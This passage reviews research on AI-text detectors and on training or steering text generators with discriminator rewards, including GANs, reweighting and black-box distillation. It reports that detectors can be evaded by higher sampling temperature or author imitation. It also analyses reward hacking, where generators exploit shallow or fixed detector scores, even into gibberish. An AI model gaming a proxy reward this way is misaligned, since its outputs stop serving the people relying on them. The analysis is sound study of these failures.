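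Variety is only one property, so the researchers also searched for the direction in GPT-2's internal representation where the reversal was strongest. Let g be the difference between a machine and a human text in ordinary writing, and s the same difference in imitations. They chose the direction w, of length 1, that makes this sum as negative as possible:

R(w) = Σ (w · g)(w · s)

A term is negative when the machine text lies on opposite sides of the human text in the two settings. Finding such a direction is weak evidence by itself, because one nearly always exists if g and s aren't parallel. A more useful test found that, across 45 combinations of model and source, the gap between human and machine text along this direction had a rank correlation with AUROC of −0.77 or stronger for six of the seven scores. The scores could still separate texts along this direction after the researchers shuffled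 the tokens, so the cue doesn't depend on the text making sense.

Sampling may explain part of the reversal. The models generated text at a temperature of 1, and the book imitations came from small base models, which tend to produce more surprising words than chat models. In the tests of 37 decoding settings, probability scores reversed when machine text was more surprising than human text. Running the same base models without the author training would separate the effect of imitation from that of sampling.

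RoBERTa detectors trained on labelled texts had a different problem. They seldom reversed completely, but their AUROCs were often close to 0.5 on unfamiliar styles:

| Trained on | Books | Blogs | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Books | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary text and books | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

A broader training set again fixed the failures it covered, but helped only a little with blogs. Results on blogs also varied widely between models. The detector trained on ordinary text had an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen's posts but only 0.47 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

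### Predictability as the cue that transfers

Smirnov (2026) argues in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that predictability is the main cue that carries over to unfamiliar models. In this account, a network like ELECTRA already represents how typical a text is before anyone trains it as a detector, and fine-tuning mostly strengthens its response to that property.

A linear classifier on an ELECTRA network without detection training had an AUROC of 0.752 on text from unfamiliar models. The fine-tuned network reached 0.831, so about three quarters of its advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) was available before fine-tuning. Smirnov also split the detector's score into the part that follows the original representation and the part that fine-tuning added. On unfamiliar models, the original part had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.86, while the added part had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60.

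In one experiment, raising the sampling temperature made 86 of 100 previously detected machine texts pass as human. In another, correcting the grammar in essays by non-native writers, with little change in length, raised the essays' machine scores by 0.15 to 0.21. Both results are consistent with a detector that treats typical text as machine-generated.

The evidence that this property is predictability is less clear. When Smirnov compared human and machine texts with the same internal typicality, AUROC on unfamiliar models fell from 0.85 to 0.58. But the direction used to measure typicality is close to the average difference between machine and human texts (cosine 0.79), so matching texts on typicality necessarily removes much of that difference. Matching them on perplexity under a separate language model lowered AUROC only to 0.83, so the internal cue must include something that ordinary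 perplexity doesn't capture.

A detector that flags typical writing also flags polished human prose. At its default threshold, the ELECTRA detector flagged 33.5% of *New York Times* articles and 70% of formal essays by native English-speaking students. With a threshold that caught 90% of machine text from familiar sources, it flagged 5.5% of the essays. Catching 90% of text from unfamiliar models required a much lower threshold, at which the detector flagged 69% of formal human writing from other collections.

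Smirnov concludes that no detector can generalise to new models without over-flagging formal writers. Six families of correction failed to remove the problem, which supports the claim for this kind of detector. A comparison of 56 public detectors found a rank correlation of −0.85 between fairness to formal writers and accuracy on unfamiliar models. However, the comparison left out 20 detectors that did badly on both measures, which makes the trade-off look stronger than it is.

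Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are also partial exceptions, because they compare a text's surprisal with the surprisal expected in its context. Neither rated formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing, whereas log-rank did so in 91% of pairs. In these tests, however, Binoculars caught only 15.9% of text from unfamiliar models, while the trained representation caught 96.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

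The results on imitation are consistent with this account. According to Smirnov, between 74 and 98% of output from commercial models of 2025 has lower perplexity than the median text of the same length by a professional writer. A detector that has learned to flag predictable text can therefore work on a new chat model, but it fails if a high temperature or training on an author's work makes the output less predictable than human writing.

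### Commercial detectors

The best evidence that machine text can be recognised in practice comes from commercial detectors. The research organisation Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. The human texts were 495 passages by 99 authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and all predated ChatGPT's release.

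With simple prompts, each detector missed at most 0.7% of the machine texts. Originality.ai flagged 19 of the 495 human passages (3.8%), while Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. The actual false-alarm rate of either of those two could still be up to about 0.6%, so a university that checks thousands of essays could still falsely accuse some students.

Epoch AI then gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by an author and asked for new text in the same style. This produced 297 imitations. The table shows the share that each detector missed.

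| Detector | All imitations | Scientific writing |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 18% | 29% |

The detectors missed only 1 to 5% of imitated fiction, so most of Pangram's errors came from scientific writing. It did worst on scientific text by Gemini, missing 48%, or 16 of 33 passages (one per scientific author). With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

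These detectors did far better on fiction than the probability scores did on imitations of Austen and Twain. This may be partly because the commercial products learn from large collections of labelled text. The generators also differed. Epoch AI prompted chat models, whereas Gao and colleagues trained small base models on each author's books. A chat model given a few examples in a prompt may keep much of its usual style.

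Near-perfect detection of plain text doesn't prove that the detectors work on models they haven't encountered, because companies can retrain their products when a new model appears. GPTZero's version dates from May 2026. Customers have little reason to care whether the accuracy comes from a general cue or from frequent updates, as long as the updates arrive in time. The Decoder reports that Pangram's founder calls the system a black box, so its results show how often it is right but not which features it uses.

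### Evidence of origin and evidence of quality

Style, like the traces of truncation, can be good evidence of a text's origin even though it doesn't measure quality. Imitation makes a "human" verdict less informative, especially for scientific writing, but a "machine" verdict can still be useful.

Even a detector that could always tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text could give a model's best and worst essays the same score, so it would be no help in choosing between them.

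Actual detectors give different scores to texts of the same origin, but they can favor the text a reader would like less. In Smirnov's experiments, correcting an essay's grammar made it look more machine-generated, so a writer trying to get a higher human score would leave the mistakes in. Raising a model's temperature also made its output look more human.

Fast-DetectGPT rated Phi-4's imitation of Austen as more human than the real Austen in 94% of pairs, even though the imitations were less coherent by one measure. Gao and colleagues measured how widely the meaning varies from sentence to sentence, with higher values for less coherent text. Austen's own passages averaged 4.44 and the imitations 5.43.

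## What a generator is rewarded for when the detector reads only shallow cues

A detector that gives higher scores to essays with grammatical mistakes does limited harm if it only labels finished texts. But if developers train a generator on that score, the generator learns to produce whatever raises the score.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the standard form of this training. Two networks alternate: the discriminator learns to distinguish real examples from generated ones, then the generator changes so that its output gets a higher score. Goodfellow and colleagues worked with images, where the generator can make a pixel slightly lighter if that improves the score. It can't change a word slightly in the same way, so researchers who work with text usually treat the score as a reward and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring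 texts more probable.

### The ideal discriminator

Let p(x) be the probability that a text drawn from the human collection is x, and q(x) the probability that the generator writes x. The discriminator's output D(x) is its estimate of the chance that a person wrote x, given equal numbers of human and machine texts. Its training objective favours high probabilities for the correct labels, so for each text it should maximise:

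p(x) ln D(x) + q(x) ln(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative to zero gives the ideal discriminator:

D(x) = p(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x))

If a text is three times as common in the human collection as in the generator's output, D(x) is 0.75. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is why *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a mathematical primer, calls the ideal discriminator a density-ratio object. A convenient reward is the logarithm of its odds:

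reward(x) = ln(D(x) ÷ (1 − D(x))) = ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

This is positive for texts that the generator writes too rarely and negative for texts that it writes too often. The average reward over the generator's output is:

Σ q(x) ln(p(x) ÷ q(x)) = −KL(q‖p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. The average reward therefore can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only if the generator reproduces the human distribution exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues used a slightly different objective, but proved that it has the same single optimum.

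Quality doesn't appear anywhere in this derivation. Even an ideal discriminator rewards the generator for matching the human collection, including its clichés and mistakes.

### A discriminator limited to a few features

Now suppose that the discriminator uses only some features of a text, f(x), such as its word counts. Let p_f(z) be the share of human texts whose features have the value z, and q_f(z) the share of generated texts. The discriminator has to give every text with the same features the same score, so the earlier calculation now applies to groups of texts:

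reward(x) = ln(p_f(f(x)) ÷ q_f(f(x)))

The average reward is −KL(q_f‖p_f). It reaches its maximum of zero once the features are as common in the generated texts as in the human ones, however good or bad the texts are. The full difference between the generator and the human collection has two parts:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q_f‖p_f) + average over z of KL(q(x | z)‖p(x | z))

The reward depends only on the first part. The second part measures the difference between human and generated texts that have the same features, and the generator gains nothing by reducing it.

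A discriminator that only counts how often each word appears gives a generator the same reward for "Mia lost her key. She called a locksmith. He opened the door." as for "He opened the door. She called a locksmith. Mia lost her key." An article of ten different sentences has 3,628,800 possible orders, and all of them earn the same reward.

A program that copied human articles and shuffled their sentences would match the human word counts exactly. The discriminator would be right 50% of the time, and the program would already have the highest possible average reward, so further training would not teach it to put the sentences back in order.

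### When the reward raises quality

A reward that ignores quality can still improve it by accident. To see when, it helps to model training as a reweighting of the generator's texts. Multiply the probability of each text by exp(t × reward) and rescale, where t is the strength of the training:

q_t(x) = q(x) exp(t × reward(x)) ÷ Σ q(y) exp(t × reward(y))

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain that this is the exact solution to the objective behind most fine-tuning on rewards, which is to maximise the average reward minus 1/t times the divergence from the original model. With the restricted reward and t = 1, the formula simplifies to:

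q₁(x) = p_f(f(x)) × q(x | f(x))

The trained generator has the human frequencies for the features. Among texts with the same features, it keeps its old habits.

Here is an invented example with a discriminator that checks only whether a text contains a rare word:

| | Human texts | Generated texts | Reward | Coherent share of generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a rare word | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 50% |
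| Without a rare word | 40% | 80% | −0.69 | 80% |

Before training, 74% of the generated texts are coherent and the average reward is −0.33. At t = 1, 60% of the texts contain a rare word and the average reward, recalculated for the new generator, is zero. But only 62% of the texts are now coherent, because 50% of this generator's texts with a rare word are coherent, compared with 80% of those without one. If these two rates were swapped, the same training would raise coherence from 56% to 68%.

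The direction depends on how reward and quality are related in the generator's own output. Differentiating the weighted average with respect to t gives the general rule:

rate of change of average quality = Cov(quality, reward)

As the strength t increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance of quality and reward over the generator's texts at that strength. This covariance is positive if better texts tend to get higher rewards. By the same rule, the average reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which is never negative. The average of a fixed reward can therefore keep rising while quality falls. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives this case from the same identity.

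*Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version for training of any strength. Training multiplies each text's probability by a weight, and the total change in quality equals the covariance between these weights and quality. In the example, the weights at t = 1 are 3 for texts with a rare word and 0.5 for the others. Their covariance with coherence is −0.12, so coherence falls from 74% to 62%.

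Sargood and colleagues also show that no way of combining easily computed scores can recover information that the scores don't contain. The rare-word feature accounts for only 7.5% of the variation in coherence, so even a discriminator redesigned to predict coherence from that feature would miss the rest. But they prove that light training on an incomplete score still raises quality if the score is close enough to the best estimate of quality that the features allow, and if this estimate varies between texts. A detector's score has no such guarantee, because its developers fitted it to labels of whether a human or a machine wrote each text, rather than to ratings of quality.

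The reweighting model is idealised. A real generator uses the same network weights for all its texts, so learning to use more rare words may also change how coherent its texts are. Coherence could rise or fall, since the reward doesn't push it either way.

### If nobody retrains the discriminator

The limit of zero applies only to a discriminator fitted to the current generator. If developers keep the original discriminator, the generator can get a higher reward by going past the human frequencies. In the example, at t = 2, rare words appear in 90% of generated texts, compared with 60% of human texts. The original discriminator's average reward rises to 0.92, and coherence falls to 53%.

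Dubois and colleagues found that the detector Binoculars scores nonsense sampled at high temperature as more human than human writing. A generator trained against a fixed copy of Binoculars could therefore earn the highest rewards by writing gibberish.

The covariance can also change sign during training. Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways quality can change as training gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall throughout. They looked for these patterns by generating many answers and choosing the one that a small reward model scored highest. In some runs, true quality, which they measured with a separate reward model, rose and then fell as the number of answers increased. When higher scores went with lower quality throughout, it was best to use the original generator unchanged.

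*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a reason for such reversals. A score may track the true goal well in ordinary behaviour, but training on it leads to behaviour that was previously very rare, where the score no longer tracks the goal. In a traffic simulation, a program trained on a proxy score learned to stop cars indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. A covariance measured before training is therefore a guide only to the first small steps of training.

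### A worked example with three decoders

The results of Ippolito and colleagues, who had people and detectors judge text from one model under three decoders, can show how the calculation works with published numbers. Let the reward be 1 minus BERT's accuracy and, as a rough stand-in for quality, take 1 minus the trained raters' accuracy:

| Decoder | Reward | Stand-in for quality |
|---|---|---|
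| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Untruncated | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The covariance is −0.0016 and the correlation is −0.77. Suppose a generator uses each decoder for a third of its texts and training reweights the three shares:

| Strength t | Top-k | Nucleus | Untruncated | Average reward | Average stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.173 | 0.293 |
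| 10 | 18% | 37% | 45% | 0.186 | 0.281 |
| 30 | 4% | 34% | 62% | 0.199 | 0.273 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.210 | 0.290 |

The generator drops top-k sampling first because it earns the least reward, although top-k text fooled the raters most often. Later the generator also drops nucleus sampling, and the stand-in recovers most of what it lost. Because the stand-in falls and then rises, the negative covariance at the start doesn't predict its whole course.

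These numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about trained generators. With only three points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 44% of the time. Without top-k, the text with the higher reward also fooled the raters more often. Fooling raters is also different from writing well, since a dull paragraph can look human.

Another weakness is that each reward comes from a detector trained on that decoder's own text, whereas a generator in training would be scored by one discriminator at a time. The correlation depends heavily on which discriminator is used. Based on the figures in the 2020 version of the paper, it is −0.83 with the detector that Ippolito and colleagues trained on text from all three decoders. It is +0.51 with the one they trained only on untruncated text, because that detector labels nearly all top-k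 text as human.

The positive result may be more relevant at the start of training. If the generator samples without truncation, the discriminator would train on untruncated text and learn that machine text contains too many improbable words. The generator could then raise its reward by using fewer of them, which readers would probably welcome.

### Ratings that rise and then fall

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on how quality varies with probability. Crowd workers rated texts from the same GPT-2 model that Ippolito and colleagues used, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". This measures quality more directly than asking who wrote a text.

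In one experiment, the workers rated 100 continuations of equal length, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities under the model. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, a decline that Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. An earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), gives examples. After an opening about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was reasonable, while one at −14 just repeated the opening. In another example, a continuation at −229 broke down into invented names and symbols.

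The 2020 version puts the turning point at a log-probability of −58.09. If the texts had 30 tokens, as in the main experiment, this is an average surprisal of 1.94 per token, or a perplexity of about 7. Fewer than 0.5% of the texts that GPT-2 produced without truncation were more probable than that point. So for nearly all of its output, more probable text tended to be better.

Whether a discriminator raises or lowers quality therefore depends on where the generator starts. Suppose the discriminator measures only surprisal, and human writing has a higher surprisal than the best-rated machine text. This is plausible, since the human texts in the study by Dubois and colleagues had a perplexity of 14.3, although under a different model. An untruncated generator, whose text is more surprising than human text, would then get more reward by becoming more predictable, and its ratings should rise.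 A moderately truncated generator, with a surprisal between the best-rated level and the human level, would get more reward by becoming less predictable, and its ratings should fall. If the generator repeats itself endlessly, becoming less predictable would improve quality at first.

The main experiment, with over 38,000 paired ratings, supports the first of these predictions. Across settings of temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling, text sampled without truncation got the lowest ratings and text from nucleus sampling got the highest. Zhang and colleagues explain that training penalises GPT-2 more for giving good text a low probability than for giving bad text a high one, so the untruncated model produces a good deal of bad text.

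These results also cast doubt on the stand-in for quality in the three-decoder example. The students in the study by Ippolito and colleagues mistook untruncated text for human writing more often than nucleus text, while the crowd workers rated untruncated text worst. Sample size and settings may each explain some of this disagreement. The students judged 192-token passages, with nucleus text sampled at p = 0.96, whereas the crowd workers judged 30-token passages, with p no higher than 0.9.

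Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, compared stories, free text, summaries, dialogue and translation, and found that the relation between quality and probability differed drastically between them. For tasks with a definite input, such as translation, decoders that search for probable text seemed to work better than those that draw words at random. The turning point for GPT-2's continuations may therefore not apply elsewhere.

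### Does retraining the discriminator solve the problem?

Adversarial training changes which cues the discriminator can use. Once the generator matches human word counts, those counts no longer help distinguish its text from human text. A discriminator retrained on the new output can improve only by finding another cue, perhaps sentence order or coherence, which the generator then has to match as well.

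The rare-word example shows why this could work. Suppose 95% of human texts are coherent, whether or not they contain a rare word. At the start, an ideal discriminator that uses only rare words is 70% accurate, and one that also uses coherence is 73.5% accurate. Once the generator has matched the share of rare words, the rare-word discriminator falls to 50%, while one that uses coherence can still reach 66.5%. Coherence then adds 16.5 points of accuracy instead of 3.5. A discriminator that relied on coherence alone would give coherent texts a reward of 0.43 and incoherent ones −2.03, so quality would start to rise.

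Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the human one if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and each change is small and improves the objective. They noted that training the discriminator fully at every step would take too much computation and would overfit a limited dataset, so in their experiments they updated it once for each update of the generator. If the generator changes too much between the discriminator's updates, it can start producing nearly the same output every time.

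A text discriminator can learn a deeper cue only if its input contains that cue. A discriminator given only word counts can't learn sentence order no matter how often developers retrain it, just as DeBERTa couldn't learn from line breaks, because its tokenizer removed them.

The discriminator must also be able to learn the deeper cue from the available examples. RoBERTa's results in the line-break audit partly support the objection, since the network learned something more general after losing the easy cue, though it remained mediocre on other datasets. But it may have learned another shallow cue, since text has many, such as comma frequency and the spacing of repeated words, and the training objective doesn't favor coherence over them.

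Finally, the generator must be able to match the shallow cues. If it always uses top-k sampling with k = 40, for example, the discriminator can still reliably identify machine text by the words missing from it. In long texts, even a small mismatch in word frequencies can be enough to do this.

Even if all the conditions hold, the generator ends up with the average quality of the human collection, which is an improvement only if it started lower. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that people make errors that a perfect model wouldn't imitate. In the rare-word example, if 99% of a generator's texts were coherent, it would get a reward of 1.61 for each incoherent text, and training would favour such texts until they made up 5% of its output.

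## Generators trained or steered by detector scores

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) examined which cues a detector's score would reward, but did not train a generator on that score. Their generator was the model behind Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests short answers to emails. They trained a second network to read an email and a reply and judge whether a person or the model wrote the reply.

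The network was right 62.5% of the time. Kannan and Vinyals then had it rank 100 generated replies to each of 100 emails. Its scores rose strongly with length, and even incoherent long replies got high scores. Among replies of equal length, it gave low scores to stock answers such as "Thank you!" and ranked "Ya" above "Yes".

Both cues match known faults of the generator, which gave replies that were too short and repeated the same few phrases too often. A generator trained on this score would probably have become less dull at first. But "Ya" isn't a better answer than "Yes", and a fixed reward for length would keep favoring longer replies with no obvious limit. Kannan and Vinyals say they have no evidence that a model that fools the detector would do better with human raters. They also point out that detectors have more trouble with randomly sampled replies than with replies found by searching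 for probable text, but people tend to prefer replies produced with some search.

### A reward for human-like dialogue

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, used film subtitles to train a generator to reply to preceding lines of dialogue. The reward was a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the reply. One version gave every word in a reply the same reward, and another calculated a separate reward for each word.

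To measure the result, they trained a separate detector, the evaluator, and defined adversarial success as 1 minus its accuracy. A value of 0.5 means the evaluator does no better than chance. They also measured how accurately a classifier could tell generated replies from random human lines. Low accuracy on that test suggests the generator's replies are close to random.

| System | Adversarial success | Accuracy against random lines |
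|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, beam search | 0.037 | 94.2% |
| Ordinary training, greedy decoding | 0.049 | 94.5% |
| Ordinary training, random sampling | 0.372 | 67.9% |
| Adversarial training, one reward per reply | 0.080 | 94.5% |
| Adversarial training, one reward per word | 0.098 | 95.2% |

Random sampling fooled the evaluator far more often than adversarial training did. A developer who looked only at the table's first column would therefore choose sampling, even though it produced the worst replies of the methods listed. Li and colleagues describe those replies as sometimes incoherent, irrelevant or ungrammatical, and one of them mostly repeats the word "objects".

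Li and colleagues also ran the evaluator on four tests where the correct accuracy was known. In two of them, both classes came from the same source, so the correct accuracy was 50%. In the other two, it was 100%: the evaluator had to tell real replies from random lines in one, and from the line after the real reply in the other. The average error over the four tests was 0.193 for the evaluator they used and 0.232 for one based on word counts.

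Any evaluator should get about 50% when both classes are the same. If this one did, all of its error came from the other two tests, where its error must have averaged 0.386. That is 61% accuracy, compared with 54% for the word-count evaluator under the same assumption. The evaluator therefore recognised greedy machine replies with 95% accuracy but was only moderately better than guessing at whether a human line fitted the conversation. A reward from a similar network would contain little information about relevance.

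Li and colleagues nevertheless found that human judges preferred the adversarially trained system. Three judges compared 200 pairs of replies and chose the adversarial system's reply in 62% of cases and the baseline's in 18%. For three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. These results are the best early evidence that a human-versus-machine reward can improve text.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the reward. The baseline was an older system that reranks candidate replies, not the same generator without adversarial training. Li and colleagues also alternated the reward with ordinary training on human replies, because the reward alone made perplexity shoot up within hours. The evaluator still recognised over 90% of the adversarial replies as machine-generated, so the judges can't have preferred them for being indistinguishable from human ones.

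The same method did not clearly improve machine translation. Li and colleagues suspect that it helps most when generated text starts out far from human text. That would fit a dialogue model whose main fault is dullness, since readers would like almost any move towards human variety.

### The comparison with likelihood training

Other researchers built many more text generators on the same principle, known as generative adversarial networks (GANs). Most reported better sentences than likelihood training, the ordinary method of training a model to predict the next word of human text. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) objected that lowering the temperature also gives better sentences but makes them less varied, and that most of these comparisons had ignored variety.

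A common test used text from a small artificial network and measured the quality of generated text by the probability that network assigned to it. Four GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, where lower is better. The likelihood-trained model scored worse than all four at a temperature of 1 (9.40) but better than all four at 0.4 (5.50). Its best score, 4.58, came at a temperature near zero, where it wrote the same sequence every time.

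Caccia and colleagues therefore measured both quality, using BLEU, and variety, using Self-BLEU. BLEU measures how much the word sequences in generated text overlap with human text. Self-BLEU measures how much each generated sentence overlaps with the others, so a high value means repetitive output. The table gives BLEU, then Self-BLEU, for sequences of up to five words.

| Source of text | Image captions | News |
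|---|---|---|
| Human training data | 0.22 / 0.42 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.18 / 0.49 | 0.09 / 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.16 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.25 |
| RankGAN | 0.16 / 0.62 | 0.09 / 0.30 |
| TextGAN | 0.21 / 0.75 | 0.13 / 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.21 / 0.51 | 0.27 / 0.51 |
| Likelihood training | 0.21 / 0.38 | 0.32 / 0.41 |

On captions, no GAN beat likelihood training on either measure. On news, the likelihood-trained model, run at a temperature of 0.8, beat LeakGAN on both. Three other GANs produced more varied news, but their BLEU scores were less than a third of the likelihood-trained model's. When Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature, the likelihood-trained model gave the better combination of quality and variety throughout.

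They also built their own GAN and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as for likelihood training. The best versions had the lowest learning rates and a long period of likelihood training first, so adversarial training had probably changed them little. Entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, so much of the apparent gain in quality may have been equivalent to lowering the temperature.

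BLEU is a poor substitute for human ratings, as Caccia and colleagues acknowledge. When they set the temperature so that the model's BLEU score matched that of human text, its sentences made little sense. The sentences were consistently good only when the score was twice as high. The results also do not show that the discriminators' cues were at fault, since Caccia and colleagues blame the difficulty of training a generator through discrete word choices. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later narrowed the gap considerably, with slightly better global consistency than likelihood training but worse local consistency.

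### Summaries at three temperatures

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, tested more directly what a discriminator rewards. They used one model to summarise news articles at temperatures of 0, 1 and infinity (at which every token is equally likely). They trained a separate discriminator on the summaries from each temperature, and another on all three sets. The table gives the average probability each discriminator assigned to a text having been written by a human.

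| Trained on | Human | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Infinite temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Infinite temperature | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The discriminator trained at temperature 0 rated random tokens as more human than real summaries, an error that Bakhtin and colleagues had also found in their detector. The second row is most relevant to GANs, which usually sample at temperature 1. A generator whose samples score 0.23 could more than triple its reward by always choosing the most probable word. The discriminator would then score the generator's summaries almost the same as human ones, whatever their quality. This may be one reason entropy fell so quickly in the experiments by Caccia and colleagues.

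Scialom and colleagues then trained generators with either samples at temperature 1 or more cautious sampling (a mixture of nucleus sampling and a temperature of 0.2). They used the language models T5-small and BART, which is larger. ROUGE, like BLEU, measures overlap with human-written text.

| Model and training | Questions (BLEU-4) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, likelihood | 19.65 | 40.37 |
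| T5-small, GAN at temperature 1 | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| T5-small, cautious GAN | 20.55 | 40.61 |
| BART, likelihood | 22.68 | 40.90 |
| BART, cautious GAN | 23.05 | 41.12 |

With the usual sampling, scores on both tasks were lower than with likelihood training, by almost 4 points for summaries. With cautious sampling, they were 0.2 to 0.9 points higher than with likelihood training. These gains are small, but for the questions they are probably not noise, since the standard deviation of T5-small's BLEU-4 score over ten training runs was less than 0.09.

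Three professional English speakers also rated the questions from 1 to 5.

| Questions by | Fluency | Relevance | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.66 | 4.31 | 4.22 |
| BART, likelihood | 3.80 | 4.43 | 4.11 |
| BART, cautious GAN | 4.36 | 4.45 | 4.01 |

The GAN's questions sounded much better but were, if anything, slightly harder to answer. The gain in fluency is odd because the reward was for resembling human writing, yet the generator's fluency score moved further from the human score. An ideal discriminator would have penalised questions that were too polished. Scialom and colleagues suggest that people write more informally and make grammatical mistakes. The sampling may also have contributed by concentrating training on the model's most probable phrasings.

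### Selecting from a fixed generator

A discriminator can also steer a generator without changing it. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) gave a language model 120-token openings from news articles and books and had it write the next 40 tokens. They trained a discriminator to tell these continuations from the human ones. Both kinds of continuation followed the same openings, so the discriminator couldn't succeed just by recognising a subject or a source.

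The discriminator's score D then reweights the language model's probabilities m:

new probability of x ∝ m(x) × D(x) ÷ (1 − D(x))

This is the reweighting formula for training on a reward, with a strength of t = 1 and the log-odds as the reward. With an ideal discriminator, it gives exactly the human distribution. Deng and colleagues approximated it by drawing 10,000 continuations and picking one with probability proportional to its odds. For example, three candidates with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 have odds of 1, 0.25 and 0.053, so the program would pick them 77%, 19% and 4% of the time.

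The procedure limits how much the discriminator can distort the generator's output. With 10,000 candidates, no continuation can become more than 10,000 times as likely as it was under the language model alone. Gibberish that the language model would almost never generate therefore stays rare, even if the discriminator gives it a high score.

Reweighting lowered perplexity on news from 14.9 to 12.4, while an ordinary language model with the same total number of parameters reached 13.9. Deng and colleagues also asked people to choose the better continuation for 333 openings:

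| Comparison | Share of openings where judges preferred the reweighted text |
|---|---|
| Original model, left-to-right discriminator | 52.9% (not significant) |
| Original model, two-way discriminator | 56.3% |
| Original model, larger two-way discriminator | 58.9% |
| Larger language model, two-way discriminator | 57.9% |
| Larger language model, larger two-way discriminator | 59.9% |

The gains over the original model are modest, but that same model wrote all the candidates, so only the selection can explain them. The detector score must therefore have been positively related to quality among those candidates.

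Deng and colleagues, like Bakhtin and colleagues, expect a discriminator to learn mainly what machine text looks like, because its structure is simpler. Reweighting then mostly removes the worst continuations and can't supply good ones that the model would never write. It also slightly reduced repetition, though the reweighted text still repeated itself more than human text did. Repetition is a shallow cue, but readers dislike it, so a reward for avoiding it can raise quality.

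### A better model as the standard

The strongest evidence in favour of a discriminator's reward comes from a task without human text. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, wanted small models to learn from GPT-5-Chat, a larger OpenAI model whose internal probabilities they couldn't access. They collected its answers to 200,000 prompts and trained a discriminator to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt. For each pair, the discriminator minimises:

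loss = −ln σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

Here D is an unrestricted score, and σ converts the difference between the teacher's and student's scores into a probability. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69, if the two answers get the same score, and 0.13 if the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher. The student's reward is the score of its own answer.

GPT-4o graded the answers to 500 held-out prompts. The teacher scored 51.7.

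| Student | Before training | Copying the teacher's answers | Discriminator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Training on the discriminator's reward scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than copying, a form of likelihood training. In almost all comparisons, human judges also preferred the adversarially trained student, choosing it more than half the time and the other model less than 30% of the time.

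The most likely reason for the difference from the older GANs is that the teacher writes better answers than the student, so evidence that the teacher wrote an answer is also evidence that the answer is good, whereas human authorship does not guarantee better text. The teacher's and student's answers also respond to the same prompt and both come from models, which removes some differences in subject and data collection that a discriminator could exploit. Students in 2025 also started from much better language models than the GANs of 2017 did.

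Comparing answers in pairs also seems to matter. When Chi and colleagues replaced the paired loss with ordinary classification, the smallest Qwen student scored 47.9, only 0.4 above the student trained by copying the teacher. The copying student shared more word sequences with the teacher than the rewarded student did but got lower grades, so the reward doesn't seem to work by making the student repeat the teacher's phrases.

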